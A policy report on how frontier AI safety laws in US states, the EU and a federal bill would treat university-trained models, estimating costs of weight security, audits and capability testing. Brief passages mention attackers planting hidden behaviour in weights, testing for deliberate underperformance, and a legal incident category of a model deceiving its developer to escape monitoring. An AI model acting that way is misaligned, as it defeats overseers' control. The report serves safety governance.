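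A university that puts a model on the market can avoid some obligations by making it open source. To qualify, it must use a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model, and it must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Under Article 53, it then does not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

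Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence limited to research or non-commercial use does not qualify for the open-source exemption. A university that releases its model weights only to researchers may therefore have more paperwork than one that allows commercial use. But it would have a better claim to the exclusion for models used solely in science.

The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Developers of a successor to Apertus that used 60% more training compute would lose the exemption and have to meet the additional duties for such models, unless they persuaded the Commission that the model posed no systemic risk.

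The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness, and models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Those models would include BLOOM and Falcon 180B but not Apertus, which came out a month after the cutoff.

### Hard cases

Suppose the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trains a frontier model and posts the weights, and someone in Brooklyn runs it. New York's act applies to any frontier model operating even partly in the state, so it covers MIT. MIT cannot use the university exemption because it is not in New York. Columbia could train and release the same model with no duties under the act. A public university such as Michigan might also fall outside the act, if "person" includes only nongovernmental bodies.

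MIT could challenge this in court, since American courts are suspicious of state laws that favour local institutions over those elsewhere. A university with its main campus in Boston and a smaller one in Manhattan might instead argue that it is "in New York state". During the legislative debate, trade groups had already complained that the bill would regulate developers across the country, in a letter published as R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*.

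Nonprofit labs are the most obvious omission. New York's exemption requires accreditation, which is for institutions that teach students and award degrees. The Allen Institute for AI does neither, so New York would treat it like a start-up. This distinction can be arbitrary. The Marin project moved from Stanford to Open Athena, a nonprofit. Had it instead moved from Columbia to a nonprofit in Manhattan, it would have lost the exemption even if its researchers, code and purpose had stayed the same.

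A New York university that releases model weights that anyone may sell probably keeps its exemption, because publishing results is a normal part of academic research. A company that builds a product on those weights has not itself used 10^26 computing operations, so it is not a frontier developer either. As a result, no one would have to publish a transparency report on the model or tell the state about a critical safety incident.

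The 2025 version of the act had a partial remedy. If a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a model and kept none, the recipient took over the developer's duties. This would have covered a spin-out company whose university handed over the model outright, but not the usual arrangement, in which the university keeps ownership and grants a licence. The 2026 definitions have no such rule, so a spin-out becomes a frontier developer only if it trains a frontier model itself. In the EU, the spin-out would probably count as the provider, because it would be putting the model on the market under its own name.

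New York's act leaves less of a gap for joint projects with companies. Its exemption covers only the university, and its definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert". The state could therefore argue that the company trained the model together with the university and must meet the act's duties. That argument would be weaker if the company had only donated computing time.

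In Europe, it would be hard to claim that science was the sole purpose if a corporate partner planned to turn the model into a product. Liane Colonna, a law professor at Stockholm University, raised this problem while the act was still a draft. She argued that the draft did not acknowledge how often research involves both public and private bodies, according to *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), Aalborg University's announcement of a seminar she gave. In her title, she asks whether the exemption is a mechanism for regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging work so that lighter rules apply.

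OpenAI shows why a legislature might hesitate to exempt all nonprofits. It began as a nonprofit in 2015, and since a restructuring in October 2025 a nonprofit foundation has controlled the company that trains its models. New York's exemption covers neither the foundation nor the company. But if a state exempted nonprofits by tax status alone, the foundation could train the models itself and license them to the company. A legislature could prevent this by denying the exemption to any nonprofit that controls a business selling AI. To qualify, the Allen Institute for AI would then have to avoid controlling any such business.

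### Whether an exemption is justified

Supporters of an exemption can point to the public value of research. Companies have little reason to pay for work that benefits everyone, while universities do it and publish the results. That is a good argument for keeping their compliance costs low, but a weaker one for removing their duties, because the lighter duties are close to what academics already do. In all three states, developers can meet the reporting duty with a model card (a document describing a model, often published with it) that includes the required items.

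The high cost of a frontier training run complicates the argument that small budgets justify an exemption. But the computing might be donated, as it was for Marin, so a research group could have an enormous amount of computing time and nobody to write a safety framework. This justifies relief from duties that take a lot of staff time, but not from reporting dangerous incidents, because such incidents should be rare.

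Non-commercial intent is also relevant, since a university has no shareholders pressing it to release a model before a competitor does. But academics compete to publish first and to gain prestige, and a university's motives don't affect what a stranger does with the weights of a model it releases.

The main argument against an exemption is that the danger comes from the model, no matter where it was trained. Gary Marcus made this point to Fei-Fei Li about SB 1047. The trade groups opposing the RAISE Act also used it, but to argue that the whole law was unnecessary. They supported Empire AI and asked why it should be exempt if models were inherently dangerous.

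Lawmakers can exempt a group because they think it is unlikely to build a dangerous model soon, without believing that dangerous models are harmless. But until a university trains a frontier model, the exemption neither reduces universities' compliance burden nor makes anyone less safe. Once one does, the reason for the exemption will be much weaker.

An academic model could pass the compute threshold and still be weaker than models anyone can download. This is a better defence of exempting universities, but it supports exempting weak models from any developer, including a company.

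Opponents can add that stolen weights are just as harmful if they come from a campus. This objection matters less if the university was about to publish the weights, since a thief would gain little beyond a head start, or perhaps a version without the final safeguards. It is much more serious if the university was keeping the weights private because the model seemed dangerous, and an exemption from security duties would then be hard to defend.

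Companies might also route their training through a university. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct that defeats a law's purpose without breaking it, and describes ways companies might do this under the EU AI Act. In New York, a company could pay for a frontier training run at a university, take an exclusive licence to the weights and argue that the exempt university was the only developer.

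The company would gain little from this now. It would probably need a frontier AI framework for its other models anyway, and New York requires no audit and sets a maximum penalty of $3 million, even for a repeat violation. The company would also have to share control of a very valuable model with professors who wanted to publish their work on it. The incentive would be stronger in a state that combined New York's exemption with Illinois's annual audits, or with a ban on risky releases. Such a state would need something like the 2025 transfer rule, extended to cover licences.

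The arguments for exemption support narrower relief than New York's clause gives. A legislature could keep universities and nonprofit labs in the lighter tier regardless of what their hospitals earn. That would spare them the framework, the fees and any audits, but they would still have to report critical safety incidents. American nuclear law similarly regulates university reactors more lightly without exempting them completely. Because the relief would be smaller, lawmakers could more safely offer it to unaccredited labs and to universities in other states.

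## What securing model weights would cost a university

Securing the weights of one frontier model might cost a university about $1 million to $17 million, depending mainly on whom it has to keep out. The low end would pay for protection against opportunistic hackers, and the high end for a reasonable defence against organised criminals and the university's own insiders. Keeping out a determined government would cost far more, and most AI companies probably can't do it yet.

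### Describing security and achieving it

SB 1047 would have required developers to have protections against unauthorised access in place before they began training a model, according to a June 2024 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under the version that reached the governor, those protections had to be "reasonable" and suited to the model's risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats". These are skilled attackers, often working for governments, who stay inside a network for months.

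There are two reasons to have security in place when training begins, even though a model's weights are still random numbers at that point. First, a training run regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, so that it can restart after a crash, and the later checkpoints are worth stealing well before the run ends. Second, *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank IAPS, points out that building security into a data centre is simpler and cheaper than adding it afterwards.

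SB 53 is much less demanding. Its only duty concerning weights falls on large frontier developers, who must publish how they secure unreleased weights and then do what they published. New York and Illinois follow the same template. None of the three states requires a particular level of security, so a rich university could comply by describing and taking ordinary precautions. A cautious lawyer would probably advise it to promise little, because breaking a promise would violate the law.

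The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act takes the same approach but could go further. A large frontier developer's framework would have to cover cybersecurity for "nonpublic model weights", and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. If those requirements named particular protections, rather than only topics a framework must discuss, developers would have to meet a federal security standard instead of just describing their own measures.

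The EU act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for models with systemic risk and for the machines they run on. But the European Commission's July 2025 code of practice exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is available to download. An academic model that passed the European threshold would have a good chance of qualifying for the exemption.

### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from RAND (2024), whose researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists. The researchers identified 38 ways to steal weights, estimated which attackers could use each one, and worked out what it would take to stop five increasingly capable groups of attackers.

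| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security software on computers |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews, qualified staff always available |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Software that makes the weights hard to copy, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme, well-funded mock attacks |
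| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, no personal devices nearby |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND also recommends independent layers of defence, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces another. It suggests two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

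The limit on how fast data can leave is meant to give a university time to notice a theft. Over a 100-gigabit connection, which many research universities have, a thief could copy a two-terabyte model in under three minutes. At 10 megabits a second, the theft would take more than 18 days, which would give someone a fair chance of noticing. But a university that also sends telescope images or genome data over that connection would have to build a separate network for the model. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether rate limits work and whether legitimate users could tolerate them.

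RAND offers the levels as benchmarks, not as a compliance standard, and does not price them. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

Companies do not seem to have moved far up this scale. In *Security*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that researchers at AI labs sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, which SL2 would forbid. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo says that Google DeepMind's published plan in 2025 was to secure a model at SL2 if it could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL3 therefore seems a reasonable upper limit on what a regulator might expect of a university.

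SL4 would probably require a dedicated building, since it covers the hardware as well as the software. The 10,000 H100 chips in the earlier example of a frontier training run draw roughly 14 megawatts with their servers. Epoch AI estimates that owning an AI data centre costs about $8.5 million per megawatt a year, so housing and running these chips would cost around $120 million a year before any special protection. That estimate assumes a 1,000-megawatt site, and a smaller one would probably cost more per megawatt.

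Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost "tens of billions" of dollars. He proposes that the government own them and run them through partnerships, as it does with the national laboratories. A university might operate one under contract but would not pay for it.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unattainable. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers can now build SL5 centres with proven technology, but only for running finished models. These centres would suit few research groups because their software is fixed, their connections are limited and physical access is restricted.

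### What is different about a campus

A company can put its model on machines that only its own staff use, but hundreds of research groups may log in to an academic supercomputer. An attacker who stole a chemistry student's password could log in to the same system that holds the weights. SL3 calls for dedicated devices, so the computing centre would have to isolate part of the machine and lose some of the flexibility that makes sharing worthwhile.

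University buildings are also easy to enter. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device, and in a building with public lectures almost anyone could plug one in.

Some of RAND's experts thought that weights could not be secure unless a developer cut the number of people who could access them to the low tens. An academic team might well be that small, but its members keep changing as students graduate, postdoctoral researchers move on and visitors come for a summer. If a quarter of a 40-person team left and was replaced each year, the university would have to revoke ten people's access and check ten newcomers.

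Many of those people would be foreign nationals, who make up most of the graduate students in computer science at American universities. Nationality is a poor guide to who will steal weights, and the frontier AI laws do not restrict foreigners' access to them. Export law could, because it can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule controlling exports of closed weights from models trained with more than 10^26 operations, then announced in May that it was dropping the rule. A similar rule in future might force a university to either give up its model or exclude some of its students from working on it.

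Of the security measures, the restricted interface would probably hurt research most. RAND reasons that most people who use a model do not need to read its weights freely, so a developer can make them work through software that prevents copying. Someone testing a chatbot does not need that access, but interpretability researchers often examine weights with newly written code and could hardly work through such software. They are also among the people with the best reasons to want an academic frontier model.

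The framework duties in the American laws cover model weights, not ideas, so publication is less of an obstacle than it might seem. A professor can describe how the team trained a model without releasing the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes another set of five levels for protecting techniques and know-how, some of which a person could reveal in a brief conversation. A law based on those levels would conflict directly with a university's purpose.

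### What defence contracts suggest about the price

The closest thing to a cost estimate for SL3 comes from defence research. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard, SP 800-171, for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information on other organisations' computers. Defence contractors must follow a version with 110 requirements, and the Defense Department checks compliance through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). RAND's SL3 includes the measures in SP 800-171 or an equivalent and, eventually, those in CMMC's highest level.

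In its 2024 rule on CMMC, the Defense Department estimated what the scheme would cost contractors:

| | Small organisation | Larger organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2: outside assessment, over three years | About $105,000 | About $118,000 |
| Level 3: engineering work, once | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
| Level 3: engineering work, each year | $490,000 | $4.1 million |

The department left the cost of meeting SP 800-171 itself out of these figures because its contracts had required compliance since 2017. For a university starting from nothing, that could easily be the largest item, and $105,000 would greatly understate the cost of Level 2.

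Universities can avoid applying the standard to a whole campus by building a secure enclave, a separate set of machines and accounts used for all work on the few projects with controlled data. The cost depends on how many people and machines the enclave includes. Staff are likely to be the main expense, since someone has to manage accounts, install updates, read the logs and help researchers whose software no longer works.

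Even large university systems are still working out how to do this. In 2025, the University of California (UC) set up a group to compare its campuses' experience with CMMC and other federal security rules, according to the *Meeting Minutes* (2025) of UCACC, the faculty senate's computing committee. Failing to comply can also be expensive. Georgia Tech's research corporation paid $875,000 that year, without admitting liability, to settle federal allegations about a cybersecurity laboratory with defence contracts. The government alleged that the laboratory had no antivirus software until late 2021 because the professor in charge objected to it.

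The cost of securing people would carry over fairly well to an AI project, since 40 researchers need about the same laptops, accounts and training whether they work on radar or language models. The cost of securing the computers would not carry over, because SP 800-171 was written for documents and ordinary office systems. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, warns that monitoring techniques that work on those systems may be infeasible at the speed at which AI clusters move data. It also points out that existing standards do not adequately cover checkpoints, each of which is a portable copy of the model.

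Security measures can also waste computing time. If monitoring or encryption slowed the $140 million run in the earlier example by 1%, the university would have to spend another $1.4 million on computing. Stopping 10,000 chips for a day to investigate an alarm would cost $480,000 at $2 per chip-hour, so the security team would be under great pressure to let the run continue.

A better standard may be coming. NIST's July draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), approaches AI data centres through high-performance computing, the field academic computing centres already work in. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes the draft as an analysis of threats and gaps with basic recommendations, so it does not yet give universities a list of requirements to price.

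### The dispute over Trellix

The University of California's attempt to put monitoring software on its employees' computers shows that security imposes burdens that do not appear in a budget. In February 2024, at the request of the university's governing board, President Michael Drake ordered every campus to strengthen its cybersecurity. The order included multifactor login and endpoint detection and response software, which watches a computer for signs of an attack and can cut it off from the network. The university chose a product called Trellix.

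Faculty objected to the plan early. In 2024 the UC Academic Senate's computing committee called it a corporate-style model that seemed unsuitable for a university where most faculty owned their devices. In *Request for a freeze on the rollout of the new cybersecurity software*, Barish (2025) wrote for UC Riverside's senate that faculty widely accepted security training and multifactor login, but asked the campus to stop installing Trellix.

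On 12 June 2025 the systemwide Assembly of the Academic Senate voted 27 to 6, with 14 abstentions, to ask the university to halt use of the software. According to the Daily Bruin (2025), UCLA's student newspaper, the resolution cited the software's ability to upload or alter files without the user's consent, possible access by government agencies, and risks to research integrity and academic freedom. Cheung, who chaired the Academic Council, forwarded the request and asked that faculty help evaluate any such software in future.

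The administration refused to stop. Williams (2025), the university's chief information officer, replied that attacks on faculty accounts and research were becoming more frequent and sophisticated, and that over 600 colleges and universities used Trellix. He wrote that the software recorded metadata about files and programs and did not monitor the content of academic work for purposes unrelated to security. The University of California's *Endpoint Detection and Response (EDR) Overview* gives the example of a risky download, where the software may flag the website the file came from but does not record what the person searched for.

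That addresses concerns about the university's intentions, but many faculty were worried about what the software could do. A promise not to read files protects them less than software that cannot read them, particularly if a government agency demands access. In October the AAUP (2025), the national association of university professors, wrote to Williams objecting that the university was still expanding the software's use despite the vote.

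Software with this much access can also become a target. In May 2026, UC Riverside told staff in *Monitoring a Vendor Incident* (2026) that a supplier of endpoint security had had an incident in its testing systems. The campus had no indication that any UC system was affected.

Some events support the administration's case. UCACC (2025) recorded in December that the university's security measures had apparently detected and isolated an attack in late 2025. By October, campuses were reporting over 90% compliance with the new requirements, and Williams had acknowledged failures in communication about privacy and transparency. The rollout went relatively smoothly at UC Santa Cruz, which had consulted faculty from the start and granted exceptions.

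The monitoring continued under compromise terms. UCACC's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) report that by April 2026 every UC location had a process for opting out with good reason, and that the supplier negotiating a new contract at the time could divide systems into three tiers. In July the university signed a systemwide endpoint security agreement with CrowdStrike. UC Systemwide Procurement's *CrowdStrike* (2026) puts the saving at 61% of the initial price.

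RAND places commercial endpoint security at SL1, its lowest level. A university whose faculty fought over that for more than a year would find it very hard to impose SL3, which adds continuous monitoring of how people use the weights. But that dispute was about everyone's everyday computers, while an enclave would limit monitoring to people who had chosen to join one project and to machines they used for nothing else. This is a strong reason to prefer an enclave even if it costs more.

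### Weights that the university plans to publish

Most large academic models so far have ended up with open weights. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public, and the American framework duties apply only to unreleased or nonpublic weights. An open project therefore has to decide what protecting its weights is worth in the months before release.

Keeping model weights secret does little good if the university is certain to publish them, since a thief would only get them earlier. A project that published its checkpoints during training would have hardly any secret weights to protect.

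Securing the weights before release matters much more if the university might decide not to release them. Suppose the team tests the finished model and finds that it gives real help with making a biological weapon. The team can withhold the model only if nobody has already taken a copy, and the university can't know in advance whether it will need to withhold it. The case for protection before release is therefore strongest when a model might be more capable than anything already available, and weak when it is clearly less capable.

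Tampering is a risk even for a model that will be made public. An attacker who altered the weights or the training data before release could plant a hidden behaviour that every later user would download. At little cost, the university can restrict who may change the files, publish a digital fingerprint of the final weights, and let users check their copies against it. Those checks would not reveal an alteration made during training, so the team would also need reliable logs of who changed what.

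### A low and a high estimate

Suppose a university trains one model with 10^26 operations, using $140 million of rented computing and a team of 40. If it only had to describe its existing security, one engineer might be able to do that in two weeks, at a cost of less than $10,000, but protecting the weights would cost more.

The low estimate assumes the project aims for SL2, lasts 18 months and ends with publication of the weights. The cloud provider guards the building, and the university's existing security team covers nights and weekends. The high estimate assumes the project aims for SL3 and keeps the weights private for another 18 months. It includes eight security staff, about five to keep one person on duty at all hours and perhaps three to build and maintain the project's defences. The salaries, equipment prices, testing fees and delays are assumptions. The engineering figure is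 the Defense Department's estimate for a small organisation at CMMC Level 3.

| Item | Low: SL2 for 18 months | High: SL3 for three years |
|---|---|---|
| Security staff, at $220,000 a year each | 2 people, $0.66 million | 8 people, $5.28 million |
| Computers and security keys for the team | $3,000 each, $0.12 million | $8,000 each, $0.32 million |
| Logging and monitoring tools | $0.15 million | Included in the next item |
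| Further security engineering | – | $4.17 million |
| Software to prevent copying | – | 2 engineers for a year, $0.44 million |
| Outside testing and mock attacks | One test, $0.10 million | Three exercises, $1.50 million |
| Slower training | – | 3% of computing, $4.20 million |
| Stopping to investigate alarms | – | Three days, $1.44 million |
| **Total** | **$1.03 million** | **$17.35 million** |
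| Share of the computing cost | 0.7% | 12% |

The high total may count some work twice, since the Defense Department's engineering estimate probably includes tasks that the eight staff would do. It could also be much too low, because the total would be about $47 million if the university could not separate the project from its main cluster and the department's figures for a larger organisation applied.

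Most of these costs are fixed, so they would add proportionally more to the cost of a smaller model. For a run the size of Apertus, with about $12 million of computing, the low estimate would add about 9%. The high estimate would add nearly $13 million, more than the cost of the computing.

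## Audits, safety testing and reporting

Reporting is probably the cheapest duty in these laws. A frontier developer in the lighter tier could do the paperwork for all three states for less than $40,000 a year. A university whose revenue put it in the heavier tier would also have to hire an outside auditor under Illinois law, at perhaps $300,000 to $600,000 a year. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities might cost about $120,000 to $650,000, depending mainly on how many people the tests need.

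### Who must hire an auditor

SB 1047 had a single tier, so its audit duty would have applied to every developer the bill covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the June 2024 version as requiring developers, starting in 2028, to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a model. They would also have had to certify their own compliance every year and pay a filing fee. The final bill dropped the accreditation scheme and would have required annual independent audits from January 2026.

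An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement in September 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| Law or bill | Who needs an audit | Start | What the auditor judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | Every covered developer | January 2026 | Compliance with the bill |
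| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Nobody | – | – |
| SB 315, Illinois | Large frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after qualifying if later | Compliance and internal controls |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large frontier developers, with at least $1 billion of AI spending | One year after enactment, or 90 days after qualifying if later | Compliance with the developer's own framework, and internal controls |
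| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Very large frontier developers, with at least $10 billion of AI spending | One year after the first verifier is licensed and available, or 90 days after qualifying if later | Whether the developer's safety measures are adequate |

Illinois is the only state where a university might soon have to pay for an audit. A private university there with a hospital and a frontier model would almost certainly exceed the $500 million revenue threshold. A nonprofit lab with revenue below that threshold would have no audit duty, however large its model.

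The auditor must be independent, free of financial conflicts and expert in the safety of frontier models, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The developer must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). It may set security and confidentiality rules for this access. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

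Two features of the audit duty suit academic projects badly. First, the developer must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years, which could mean forever for an open-weight model. Second, the state laws define a frontier developer as someone who "has trained" a frontier model. Read literally, this could require a university that trained one once to have an audit every year for as long as its revenue stayed above $500 million. A regulator would probably not insist on audits for a project that had closed, but the university would be relying on the regulator's discretion.

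The Illinois audit requirement may not last. Wilson Sonsini considers the Illinois act more exposed to a federal challenge than the California and New York laws because it requires an audit, and the FRONTIER Act would replace that requirement with a federal audit that no university would currently have to undergo.

Under the federal bill, an annual audit would check whether a large developer had followed its framework. A very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and the company's other safety practices are adequate. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, they are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would report at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary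 of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan.

A compliance audit is easier to pass and probably cheaper. It also gives a university another reason to promise little in its framework, and the public would then not learn much from the audit.

### What an audit involves and what it costs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a frontier audit, which it defines as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims using deep access to non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

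| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can use | Rough price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an interface, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Several months or more | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of training logs; records of past decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | $1 million or more |
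| 3 | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call these prices loose estimates with very high uncertainty. They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. As of January 2026, they considered the third level very difficult and the fourth infeasible.

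The budget of AVERI, a nonprofit institute that promotes AI auditing, allows a rough check. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that the institute, founded by Miles Brundage, was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, $300,000 to $600,000 would pay for 8 to 16 months of one person's work, or a team of four for two to four months. That is consistent with the first level, although AVERI is a think tank and its budget also pays for research and advocacy.

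The Illinois audit doesn't match any of these levels exactly. An auditor could check compliance by reading documents and interviewing staff, without testing the model, and might charge less than $300,000. However, the auditor must also assess internal controls, and few people have the expertise the act requires, which should raise the price. The range for the first level seems a fair guess until actual prices are published.

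A university's own staff would also spend time on the audit. If two people each spent two months collecting records and answering questions, that would add about $73,000, at the $220,000 a year assumed for the security staff.

Academic projects are in some ways easier to audit. When a team has already published its data, code and weights, the auditor needs few confidentiality arrangements and can repeat the tests without special access. Brundage and colleagues wrote their framework for models with private weights, and much of its secure-access procedure would be unnecessary for these open projects. They also warn that an auditor can learn little about a whole company from a short audit, because the company may have riskier models that the auditor never sees. This matters less for a project with one model, though graduate students tend to make many fine-tuned copies, and someone would have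 to keep a list of them.

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. An academic model trained with 10^26 operations might fall well outside that definition and still need an annual audit in Illinois.

The market for AI audits is also very small. Most evaluators are specialist organisations that work with a few large companies. Brundage told Fortune that accounting firms, testing firms or start-ups could enter the business. Until they do, a university with one model would compete with the largest AI companies for the same few auditors.

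University researchers could do some of the audits of other developers' models. The FRONTIER Act might make that difficult at the top tier, because a licensed verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding. Many computer science departments accept money or computing time from AI companies. The rule for ordinary audits is looser, since it only bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other.

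### Testing for dangerous capabilities

No state law requires a developer in the lighter tier to test its model for dangerous capabilities. A large frontier developer chooses which tests its framework describes. SB 1047 would have been stricter, requiring every covered developer to specify its tests before training and assess the finished model before using or releasing it. The EU act requires evaluations, including adversarial testing, for models with systemic risk.

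The simplest tests are sets of questions. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark that a group of academics and consultants released in 2024, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It cost more than $200,000 to develop, but anyone can now use it. The computing for one run is

operations = 2 × weights used per token × tokens per question × questions.

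Running the questions through a model with 100 billion weights, at 500 tokens per question, would take about 3.7 × 10^17 operations. A single H100 chip running at a tenth of its peak speed would need about an hour, which would cost $2.

Tests in which the model acts as an agent, for example by breaking into a practice computer system, use far more computing. Suppose a team runs 200 tasks ten times each and allows a million tokens per attempt. By the same formula, this would take 4 × 10^20 operations, or about 1,100 chip-hours, and cost about $2,200. Even at ten times that amount, the cost would be trivial compared with that of training.

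The main expense in safety testing is people. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, timed skilled humans on 189 of its tasks, collecting 563 attempts that totalled more than 1,500 hours. Anthropic reported in 2023 that it had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts who probed one of its models. In early 2024 OpenAI ran a trial with 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates, to test whether GPT-4 helped people plan the creation of a biological threat. A trial like this shows whether people can do more with the model than without it, which matters most, but a team can't repeat it for every new version.

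| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, at $220,000 a year each | 2 for three months, $110,000 | 4 for six months, $440,000 |
| Computing | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Outside specialists | – | 150 hours at $200, $30,000 |
| Trial with 100 participants | – | 8 hours each at $100, $80,000 |
| **Total** | **$120,000** | **$650,000** |

These staffing levels and hourly rates are assumptions. The low estimate covers public question sets and agent tasks. The high estimate adds a human trial, expert probing and an attempt to fine-tune the model to be as dangerous as possible.

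This kind of fine-tuning is especially relevant to universities because they usually publish their models' weights. Brundage and colleagues point out that testers need a version without safeguards to find the upper limit of a model's risk. Testing that version is also realistic for an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads the model can cheaply remove its safeguards.

Universities are well placed to do much of the testing. Stanford researchers built Cybench, a widely used set of 40 hacking tasks, and a large campus already has biologists, security specialists and an ethics board that can approve a human trial. A university team can also examine its own model's internals for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming, which outsiders who can only query the model cannot do. The main gap is testing that requires secret knowledge. A physics department, for example, cannot properly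 test whether a model reveals classified nuclear weapons information without security-cleared testers and a government partner.

A weaker model needs much less testing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest version is an "inability argument", which holds that the model could not cause serious harm even if someone tried to make it. An academic team could support that argument with a few cheap benchmarks if the model scored low enough. Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to add documentation costs, which templates could reduce. None of the American laws requires a safety case.

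The legal definitions only partly support the argument that a model is harmless because better ones are already available to download. California excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, but the source must be something "other than a foundation model", such as a textbook rather than a rival's chatbot. The FRONTIER Act repeats that exclusion, though its main definition of weapons risk covers only assistance "that is not publicly available", which may leave more room for comparison with models already available.

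### What a developer must write, and when

| Occasion | Any frontier developer | A large frontier developer also |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a new or substantially modified model | Publishes a transparency report with its website, a way to contact it, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Summarises its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps under its framework |
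| Every year | – | Reviews its published frontier AI framework |
| Changing the framework materially | – | Publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days |
| Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | – | Sends the state a summary of any assessment of risk from using its models internally |
| Registration, in New York and Illinois | – | Files a disclosure statement and pays fees |
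| A critical safety incident | Reports it to the state | The same |

The left-hand column is short. A team that already publishes a model card would have most of the transparency report written. Academic papers on large models often run to dozens of pages, so the extra writing might take a few hours. Maintaining the contact address is more troublesome, because someone has to take over when the student who reads the messages graduates.

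A framework is much more work because in California it must cover ten topics, from how the developer defines dangerous capabilities to who in the organisation makes sure people follow the rules. If one person spent half a year writing a first framework and getting it approved, that would cost $110,000. The California and Illinois laws also require large developers to give staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Universities generally have an ethics hotline they could adapt.

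Internal use could be the difficult part of reporting. If a university gave all its staff access to its model before release, its quarterly summaries would have to cover risks from thousands of users in hospitals, laboratories and offices. It would have very little to summarise if only the project team used the model.

The FRONTIER Act is slightly stricter on small developers than the state laws. It requires every frontier developer, not just large ones, to include the results of risk assessments in its transparency report. But the bill refers only to assessments made under a developer's framework, which small developers do not need to have. A university in the lighter tier could presumably leave those items blank, but the sponsors should make that clear.

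### The incident deadlines

California requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Levi and colleagues explain that the Illinois period begins when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California and Illinois require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The federal bill would set the same 72-hour and 24-hour limits nationwide.

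Far fewer events count as incidents than the name suggests. California's law lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

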